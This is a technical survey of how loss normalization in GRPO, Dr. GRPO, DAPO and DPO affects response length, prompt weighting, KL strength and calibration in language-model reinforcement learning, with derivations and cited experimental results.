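Both methods increased the reward and the response length at first. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO kept its response length under control. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter and its accuracy was about the same, so its main benefit was using fewer tokens.

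Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a study of the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, responses grew faster and stayed longer when training divided by the standard deviation. Training on negative advantages alone reproduced this growth, but training on positive advantages alone did not. Some of the shortening with Dr. GRPO may therefore come from no longer dividing by the standard deviation.

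### Growing responses as evidence of reasoning

The length bias attracted attention because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained base model. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on and check its work. Other groups reproduced the growth, some with PPO. But Liu and colleagues point out that the PPO code in two of these replications also divided the loss by response length, so the bias could still have contributed to the growth.

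They also found phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" in the responses of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. R1-Zero's responses contained self-reflection more often than the base model's. But on nearly half of the questions where this occurred, its responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

The paper's length measurements suggest that the bias does not explain all of R1-Zero's growth. On 500 MATH questions, the average lengths in characters were:

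| | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

The bias favours short right answers and long wrong ones, so it should have widened the gap between them, but right and wrong answers grew longer by about the same factor. The comparison is rough because R1-Zero solved most of the questions the base model had got wrong, so each row covers different questions before and after training. Dr. GRPO's responses also grew while its reward was rising, which suggests that some growth accompanies learning even without either division.

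However, longer responses are not always more accurate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares policies trained with different length penalties. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the best penalized policy scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 using about 6,600 tokens per response, while the policy trained without a penalty scored 19.5% using more than 12,000. As responses grew longer, the policy's most frequent answer to a question tended to become more accurate, but single samples disagreed with that answer more often.

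### Bias and noise under three divisors

There are three common ways to combine token losses. The per-response mean divides each response's summed loss by that response's length. The token mean adds all the token losses and divides by the total number of tokens. The third method divides every response's summed loss by the same constant. According to *ARLArena* (2026), a study of training for AI agents, the first two are the most widely used.

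*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares the noise of the three methods. It assumes that each token adds the same amount of independent noise, so the variance of a response's gradient is proportional to the response's length. Measurements on 128 responses to one mathematics question roughly fit this assumption. The table applies the paper's formulas to two responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Relative noise is the gradient's standard deviation divided by the size of its average, in the same units for all three methods.

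| Method | Long response's share of token weight | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response mean | 50% | 9.5 |
| Token mean | 91% | 16.6 |
| Constant | 91% | 16.6 |

In this example, the token mean and the constant need about three times as many responses to match the relative noise of the per-response mean. The per-response mean is less noisy because it gives less weight to long responses, but this weighting also causes the length bias.

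Dividing the loss by a constant leaves the direction of the average gradient unchanged. The token mean, which divides by the total number of tokens, has nearly the same effect if the total covers a large batch, as in the code in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models. No single response changes that total much, so dividing by it mostly affects the step size. The formula in *DAPO* instead uses the total for each prompt's group, which gives less weight to tokens from prompts with long responses.

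He et al. propose weights that are inversely proportional to length and add up to a fixed total, and they call the result unbiased. Their proof assumes that the expected gradient is the same for short and long responses, which is not true when length and accuracy are related. The setting with the least noise gives responses within a group the same relative weights as GRPO, so the length bias remains. The method does stop updates from shrinking as responses grow, but this may matter little in practice because the Adam optimizer largely cancels uniform changes in gradient size.

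In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object to the token mean for a different reason. If two right answers have 500 tokens each and two wrong ones have 1,500 each, with advantages of 1 and −1, the right answers get a total weight of 1,000 and the wrong ones get −3,000. They call this a bias, but the exact policy gradient has the same imbalance because it also sums over tokens. Their method averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights each average by its number of responses.

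### Tests that change only the divisor

*DAPO* adopted the token mean because, with the per-response mean, a model learns too little from good long solutions and is too weakly discouraged from writing long responses full of gibberish or repetition. Adding the token mean raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%, but *DAPO* considers it useful mainly because training became more stable and response length grew in a healthier way.

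Nohara and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the per-response mean can cause harm. They compared it with the token mean, keeping the division by the standard deviation in both cases. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training with the per-response mean was unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than right ones. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training was stable. The difference may arise because response lengths varied more for the Qwen model, which makes the weights more unequal. Early in training, the standard deviation of response length within a prompt was 1.10 times the mean for the Qwen model and 0.45 times for the distilled one.

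He and colleagues also used the same advantage formula with all three divisors. The table shows the percent accuracy of the best checkpoint from each run.

| Task and model | Per-response mean | Token mean | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B | 81.1 | 80.0 | 78.1 |
| Countdown, 7B | 82.7 | 80.4 | 79.0 |
| Mathematics, 3B | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

Dividing by a constant, which has no length bias, did worst on Countdown. Responses there often exceeded the length limit, and He et al. think these long responses dominated the gradient and made it noisier. On mathematics, the three methods were nearly tied.

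The better choice also seems to depend on the model. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that the token mean worked better for Qwen3-8B-Base, while the per-response mean usually worked better for the instruction-tuned version. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that the two methods' best average scores differed by at most 1.3 points, and neither method was ahead in every setting. They suggest that the token mean works better when response lengths vary widely, and the per-response mean works better when wrong answers are consistently much longer than right ones.

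The length divisor may hardly matter when answers are short. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo model on school arithmetic, where answers averaged roughly 110 to 135 tokens. One variant of GRPO replaced only the length divisor with a constant, and another also dropped the standard deviation. The second variant beat standard GRPO by 0.3 and 1.8 points in its two runs, about the size of the differences between random seeds. Average accuracy across all four variants ranged only from 49.7% to 53.7%.

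### When one kind of answer dominates

The length bias should be stronger when a model learns mainly from right answers or mainly from wrong ones, because the two effects no longer cancel. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each kind alone. Limiting responses to 8,192 tokens at test time lowered AIME 2024 accuracy by 5.3 points after training on wrong answers and by 3.8 after training on right ones. The larger drop is consistent with longer responses after training on wrong answers, although the length bias may not be the only cause. The paper's main conclusions about the two kinds of training held when the researchers corrected for the bias.

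GSPO shows the opposite effect. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports training the same vision-language model with both methods. Its responses grew longer with GRPO but shorter with GSPO. The researchers explain that GSPO clips whole responses and, with a higher upper clipping limit, removes more wrong answers than right ones. The remaining right answers then dominate, and dividing by length favours the short ones. They consider the bias "not very significant" in GRPO because right and wrong answers usually balance.

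Researchers corrected GSPO by multiplying each response's loss by its length. Responses grew longer, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by up to 2.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.9 for a 30-billion-parameter one. The training data also affected length. With GSPO, a vision-language model's responses shrank on one dataset but grew when they added harder mathematics problems.

All of these experiments use automatic checkers. In RLHF, dividing the loss by response length also gives less weight per token to long responses that score below the baseline. Its effect on length would be harder to identify, because people may prefer longer answers and reward models may give them higher scores.

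## Dividing by the spread of scores within a prompt

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives extra weight to prompts whose responses are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias, and Dr. GRPO also removes this division.

Three similar-looking operations have different effects. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives the same advantages as a leave-one-out baseline, scaled by a constant, so the average gradient keeps its direction. Dividing every advantage in a batch by one standard deviation is nearly the same as changing the step size. Dividing each prompt's advantages by that prompt's own standard deviation weights prompts differently, which can change the training objective.

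### How much each prompt counts

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact weight of a prompt when rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, with at least one right and one wrong. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

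Let $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ be the averages of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the right and the wrong responses. The group's update, leaving out clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\Big(k A_{\text{right}}\, \bar{s}_+ + (G-k) A_{\text{wrong}}\, \bar{s}_-\Big) = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big)$$

The difference $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$ is the direction that makes right responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. With the division, its weight is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Without it, the weight is the variance, $k(G-k)/G^2$. The table gives both weights for groups of eight and, in brackets, each weight as a percentage of its value for an even split.

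| Correct responses | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 (66%) | 0.109 (44%) |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 (87%) | 0.188 (75%) |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 (97%) | 0.234 (94%) |
| 4 | 0.500 (100%) | 0.250 (100%) |

A prompt with evenly split scores gets the most weight whether or not we divide by the spread. Dividing only narrows the gap in weight between that prompt and others, and does so equally for hard and easy prompts.

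With right-or-wrong rewards, group size limits how much the division can change one prompt's weight relative to another's. In groups of eight with both right and wrong responses, the standard deviation lies between 0.331 and 0.5, so the relative weight can change by a factor of at most 1.51. In groups of 64, the factor can reach 4.03. In groups of two or three, every mixed group has the same standard deviation, so the division only changes the step size.

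### The objective that GRPO climbs

As groups grow, the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. The average gradient for the prompt then becomes

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, \big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\big)$$

GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, while the version without the division performs it on the average success rate. Two papers derived this independently in October 2025: Davis and Recht's *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng's *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. Bay and Yearick credit the second paper.

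The arcsine function increases with $p$, so a policy that can solve every prompt is optimal under both objectives. Davis and Recht conclude that choosing between them is then unnecessary, although the choice may affect the course of training. They see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain success rate. GRPO code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and they also show that increasing this constant moves the objective back toward the success rate.

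The choice matters when progress on one prompt limits progress on another. Suppose a model can reach success rates of either 60% and 10% on two prompts, or 50% and 18%. The first pair has the higher average, 35% against 34%, but the second has the higher arcsine objective, 2.447 against 2.416. Similarly, when one prompt is nearly solved, success rates of 50% and 98% give a higher arcsine objective than 60% and 90%, despite a lower average.

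Small groups follow the arcsine only loosely. For a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, a group of eight responses gives on average 54% of the large-group gradient. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95% of that gradient takes 69 responses, compared with 11 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time.

They measured the shift in weight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, the division raises the share of gradient weight on prompts solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated run with groups of eight, a common size, the difficulty bias was much smaller, with the share rising from 14.3% without the division to 17.0% with it.

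### Groups without a signal

When all responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero with or without the division. This happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate and $G$ is the group size. For groups of eight, that is 0.8% for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 66% for one with a 5% success rate. On Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would provide no signal. For 11.2% of the problems, Llama's 64 attempts were either all right or all wrong.

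*DAPO* addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards such groups and draws more prompts until the batch is full. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50% when dynamic sampling was added as the last in a series of changes.

Dynamic sampling preserves the objective if the code draws the replacement prompts at random and the loss has no KL term. The discarded groups would have contributed zero, so replacing them makes the average gradient larger without changing its direction. Redrawing responses to the same prompt until the group contains both successes and failures changes that prompt's weight in the objective. A prompt with a 5% success rate gives such a group of eight only a third of the time, so redrawing roughly triples its weight. If the loss includes a KL penalty, discarding a group also discards the penalty on that prompt.

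### Evidence for the extra weight

Bay and Yearick's simulation provides the simplest evidence for the division. They represented each of 6,000 prompts with a single adjustable number instead of a language model, took starting success rates from Big-Math, and trained for 150 steps. The hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. The prompts shared no weights, so progress on one never reduced progress on another, and the simulation compares only learning speed. At equal learning rates, the undivided update is at most half as large as the divided one for every prompt, so smaller steps could account for some of the lag.

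Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, suggest why the weighting might speed up learning. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's objective (how quickly its gradient changes as the model's parameters change) is at most proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. The optimizer can therefore safely take a longer step on a prompt with low variance, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens that step. If each prompt has a single correct answer and the gradients of different prompts do not interfere, the paper's convergence bound is better with the division once the average standard deviation falls below 0.4. This result compares two upper bounds, so it does not prove that training is faster.

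The experiments include a control that divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K and groups of eight, all versions performed alike for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, per-prompt division led the undivided version by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, and the gap then narrowed. Per-prompt division also beat batch-wide division, so a larger overall step does not explain the lead.

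The results at 7 billion parameters depended on the data. When the model trained on harder problems, the methods finished in the same order, but Ge and colleagues ran this test with only one seed. When it trained on a set it had largely solved, dividing per prompt, dividing across the batch and not dividing at all ended within one standard deviation of each other across three seeds.

A variant in the same paper keeps the division but samples each prompt with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. This sampling cancels the division's effect on the objective, so the average update again follows the gradient of the success rate. The variant had a small lead on the largely solved set, so the benefit of normalized updates may not depend on the arcsine objective.

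Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that hard prompts need still more weight. Groups with no right answer drop out, so the average reward in the remaining groups overstates the success rate. For a prompt with a true rate of 5%, groups of eight that contain both right and wrong answers average 15% correct, which makes a right answer look less exceptional than it is. Yang and colleagues prove that the division does not remove this error. They also acknowledge that the group mean is unbiased over all groups. Since the dropped groups contribute nothing to the gradient, the undivided update still points in the right direction on average.

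The paper's correction gives hard prompts extra weight based on the model's recent accuracy, and it improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. This is evidence that emphasizing hard prompts can help, even if the statistical argument for it is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

Removing the division can also cause training to fail. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for output format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 30.18% with the division and 29.26% without it, but the share of correctly formatted outputs was 76.33% with it and 0% without it. Models trained without the division improved their correctness reward but never learned the format. Standardizing each reward separately before combining them raised accuracy to 32.81% and correct formatting to 80.66%.

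### Evidence for removing it

Dividing by the standard deviation is an imprecise way to help hard prompts, because it gives a prompt solved seven times in eight the same weight as one solved only once. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse a more targeted rule, which multiplies GRPO's advantages by the fraction of wrong responses, so the harder of those two prompts gets seven times the weight of the easier one. The Kimi 1.5 developers similarly sampled prompts in proportion to their failure rate.

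Extra weight on rare successes also amplifies lucky guesses. In a group of 16, a lone right answer has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. On a question with four options, random guessing gets four of 16 right on average, so a lone right answer may well be a guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives right answers the same advantage in every group and scales the advantages of wrong answers so that the total is zero.

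By the identity above, this rule gives a prompt a weight proportional to $k/G$, so it favours easy prompts over hard ones. Yet it had the best average score of the methods compared. It scored 36.61% with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, against 34.24% for GRPO, and 43.78% with a 3-billion-parameter model, against 42.80%. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that hard prompts need more weight, though the models were small and many of the gains at 0.5 billion came on tests with few possible answers. On MATH-500, the smaller model did worse with this rule than with GRPO.

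The same experiments compare advantage formulas with everything else held fixed:

| Advantage formula | 0.5B average | 3B average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, with division | 34.24 | 42.80 |
| Dr. GRPO, without division | 34.23 | 42.51 |
| RLOO, without division | 34.75 | 43.05 |

RLOO's advantages are Dr. GRPO's multiplied by 16/15, so the two methods should train almost identically. Their average accuracies still differ by about half a point, which is more than the difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Any effect of dividing by the spread of scores on average accuracy is therefore too small to distinguish from noise here.

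### When the best policy itself moves

When rewards are simply right or wrong, dividing by the spread of scores changes the trade-offs between prompts but still favours solving each one. The division can change which answer to a single prompt is best if other rewards are used.

For example, suppose a model forecasts an event that has a 70% chance of happening, and its reward is the Brier score, defined here as the negative of the squared difference between the forecast $q$ and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). As $q$ increases, the reward changes at a rate of $2(1-q)$ if the event happens and $-2q$ if it does not. At $q = 0.7$, the average rate is $0.7 \times 0.6 - 0.3 \times 1.4 = 0$, so the honest forecast earns the highest average reward.

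All responses in a group face the same outcome. If their forecasts are close together, the standard deviation of their rewards is proportional to $2(1-q)$ when the event happens and to $2q$ when it does not. Dividing by this standard deviation makes the upward and downward updates about the same size. If the event happens 70% of the time, training then pushes the forecast up in 70% of cases and down equally hard in the other 30%, so the forecast drifts toward certainty.

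*AlphaBet* (2026) observed this kind of overconfidence when training GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to forecast events. In otherwise identical runs, the division made the forecast probabilities progressively worse, whether the reward was the Brier score or a logarithmic score. The accuracy of the most likely answer did not differ significantly, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

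Dividing by the spread also changes where training settles when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a bonus for diverse answers, under which the best policy keeps giving two different answers. With groups of four, the division moves the predicted settling point from 0.875 to 0.686. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division settled at 0.695.

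### Nearly tied reward-model scores

Reward models give continuous scores, so the standard deviation of the scores within a group can be arbitrarily small. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 1.99, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01, and four responses to another score 1, 2, 2 and 3. After dividing by the standard deviation, both groups have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the top response to the bottom one 50.5% of the time in the first group and 88.1% in the second.

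Small gaps between scores are also the most likely to be reward model errors. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the ratio of signal to noise within a prompt unchanged, but it does harm by giving the noisiest prompts a larger share of the batch's gradient. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, proves that the squared error of a prompt's normalized gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. For the same amount of noise, halving the standard deviation quadruples this bound.

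*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) provides the most direct test with reward-model scores. Removing the division raised win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of open-ended instructions, and made the responses more diverse. When rewards were sparse and noise-free, removing the division had little effect. The paper concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable but harms when they are noisy and close together.

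Fractional rewards raise the same problem without a reward model. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains recommender systems and rewards a list by the share of people who named a recommended item. If only one list in a group gets a nonzero reward, a single vote out of 40 gives it the same advantage as all 40 votes. One run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model diverged, and its KL rose from 0.6 to 47. However, that run also lacked a control on length, and per-prompt division improved results for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper therefore describes the amplified vote as a worst case.

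### A different KL weight for each prompt

In GRPO the division rescales the reward but not the KL penalty, which is a separate term in the loss. As with normalized reward-model scores, this multiplies the effective $\beta$ by the standard deviation, but here each prompt $x$ has its own standard deviation $\sigma_x$. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the effective penalty weight is therefore $\beta\sigma_x$. With DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.04, the weight is 0.08 for a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, and 0.0008 for one with a standard deviation of 0.02. The penalty is weakest on prompts where the reward model's scores differ least between responses. It also weakens during training, because the standard deviation shrinks as the policy concentrates on one answer.

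For two possible answers and large groups, Vojnovic and Yun solve for the policy at which training comes to rest. They use the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi)$, whose gradient GRPO's penalty follows, although they call it the reverse KL. If the reference policy gives each answer half of the time, the better answer ends up with probability

$$\pi(y_{\text{better}}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}$$

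The reward gap does not appear in this formula. The table compares it with the undivided version at $\beta = 1$.

| Reward gap | Better answer, without division | Better answer, with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.854 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.854 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.854 |

With division, a slight preference and an overwhelming one lead to the same policy. At $\beta = 0.04$, a score gap of only 0.01 gives the better answer a probability of 0.9996, compared with 0.56 without the division. In RLHF this clearly changes the objective, because the reward model learned the size of the gap from people's comparisons.

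The size of the gap also has no effect in groups of two, where the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so only the order of the scores matters. If the same answer can get a different score each time it is read, the advantages partly reflect the gap on average, because the better answer scores higher in some comparisons and lower in others.

Moving the penalty into the reward before the division does not solve the problem, since Yao and colleagues saw training collapse with that arrangement. Dropping the division restores the reward term of the RLHF objective, apart from the constant factor $(G-1)/G$. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation gives all prompts in a batch the same effective $\beta$, but that value still changes from one batch to the next.

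## Length in reward models and in direct preference optimization

A reward model learns whatever predicts people's choices, and length helps predict them because people often prefer longer answers. The calculations so far have left this out by treating the reward as a measure of quality. Whitening rewards and dividing the loss by response length also affect length, but by distorting the optimization. If the reward itself favours length, training will make responses longer even when the code is correct.

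Even a slight length bias in the reward can strongly favor longer responses. At a KL weight of 0.04, a spurious bonus of 0.005 points per token makes a response with 100 extra tokens $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000, times more likely relative to the reference policy.

### Training on length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: WebGPT (long answers to open questions, judged by people), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogue with synthetic preferences). Responses grew longer on all three. Among responses of similar length, grouped into 20-token bins, the reward gain was only 2% of the overall gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

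They then replaced the reward model with the formula $1 - \big|\,|y|/L - 1\,\big|$, which depends only on the response's length $|y|$ and is highest at the target length $L$. The table shows how often simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred each method's responses to the starting model's. Average lengths in tokens are in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
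| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward reproduced nearly all of the improvement. A judge's preference for long answers cannot fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples gave even longer answers that did much worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by adding detail. Answers may therefore have improved in more than length, but a higher win rate is still poor evidence that a reward model has learned anything beyond length.

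The reward models amplified a mild tendency in the data. On WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores for eight responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the WebGPT data by length removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Balancing worked much better on Stack, where the policy's answers shortened to 148 tokens on average and the annotators preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time.

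### Length bias in newer reward models and judges

Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school arithmetic, using a wrong answer, a concise right answer (171 words on average) and a padded right answer (477 words on average) to each question. An older model based on DeBERTa performed at chance when choosing between the wrong answer and the concise right one, but usually chose the right answer when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to choose the right answer when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

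One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still has a positive correlation of 0.27 between score and length on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models. The two results are compatible, because longer answers in a varied dataset may also be better, and a correlation across prompts includes differences between prompts that don't affect the best policy.

Evidence on whether language-model judges favour longer answers is mixed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 models it tested as judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a bias below 0.011 in all 21 of its judges, but this result comes from one benchmark and one way of measuring length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges favoured padded answers, a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter version, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five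 usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated version of it, as they should.

### What a length correction assumes

A judge can prefer a longer answer both for its length and for the useful content it adds. A correction for length bias has to separate these two effects, but preference comparisons alone do not show how much each contributes.

A length penalty subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, which changes the best policy to

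$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha|y|}{\beta}\right)$$

The length penalty restores a quality-based objective only if the reward model adds the same unwarranted bonus $\alpha$ for every token on every prompt. If the reward model already scores padding too low, the penalty makes its error worse. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes another approach, ODIN, which trains a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length and then discards the length output. This assumes that, after training, the quality output contains all the useful information.

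Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty can make a model less accurate on factual questions and more confident. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a learned reward model, using four seeds for each penalty strength. The strongest penalty shortened responses from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 56% to 41% and raised average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, TriviaQA accuracy and confidence stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes. A likely reason is that the policy dropped expressions of doubt first, since they take up tokens and reward models tend to score them poorly.

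Evaluations can also correct for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a win rate that estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answer if both answers had the same length. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

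Holding length fixed removes any advantage that a model gains through length. This is correct if length only biases the judge, but if a model's answers are longer because they include something useful, the correction removes part of a real improvement. The method also doesn't remove all effects of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

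### Deriving DPO from the RLHF objective

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on comparisons. Its derivation starts from the best policy for the RLHF objective and solves for the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

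The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ for $\pi^*$ in the reward model's loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

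The quantity $h_\theta(y)$ is DPO's implicit reward, and $\beta$ is the KL weight from RLHF. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the policy can represent any distribution and there are unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model and cover every response.

The derivation of direct preference optimization requires the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum of its token log-probabilities. Many implementations use the average instead. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does so in its OLMo experiments, and *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of length-normalized losses. *Limite 1B* (2026) also averages, on the grounds that the gap between summed rewards grows with the number of tokens and so partly reflects length.

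The sum and the average of the per-token log-ratios can rank the same two responses differently. If the preferred response has 10 tokens, each with a log-ratio of 0.3, and the rejected one has 40 tokens, each with a log-ratio of 0.1, the rejected response has the higher sum (4 versus 3) but the lower average (0.1 versus 0.3).

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Predicted chance of preferring the first | Loss |
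|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, $\beta = 0.1$ | 3 | 4 | 47.5% | 0.744 |
| Average, $\beta = 5$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.313 |

The values of $\beta$ are typical for each method. The policy still ranks the pair incorrectly when scored by the sum, because training has made the rejected response 55 times more likely than under the reference policy and the preferred response only 20 times more likely. The policy already ranks the pair correctly when scored by the average, and the loss is less than half as large.

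Averaging also changes the best policy. If the averaged implicit reward matches the true reward up to a constant $c(x)$ for each prompt, then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y) - c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $c(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. At $\beta = 5$, a reward one point above $c(x)$ makes a 10-token response 7.4 times more likely and a 40-token response about 2,980 times more likely. DPO with a sum would multiply both by the same factor. Averaging therefore removes length from the implicit reward but puts it into the policy, where it favours long responses that score above $c(x)$ and suppresses long ones that score below it. In practice training stops far short of this optimum, so the formula gives the direction of the effect and not its size.

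### A length penalty inside DPO

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) corrects for length without breaking the derivation. It starts from an RLHF objective with a length penalty and repeats the steps above, which adds $\alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|$ inside the sigmoid. In the example above, $\alpha = 0.01$ changes the gap between the two rewards from −0.1 to −0.4, so the pair has a stronger effect on training. Pairs in which people preferred the longer answer have a weaker effect.

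The experiments used 2.8-billion-parameter models trained on dialogue and on Reddit summaries. The preferred responses were only about four tokens longer than the rejected ones in dialogue and three in summaries, yet standard DPO produced answers about twice as long, on average, as those in the data. Length explained 30% to 46% of the implicit reward's variance on the policy's own answers, but had little or no correlation with the reward on the original comparisons, so a check on held-out comparisons would have missed the bias.

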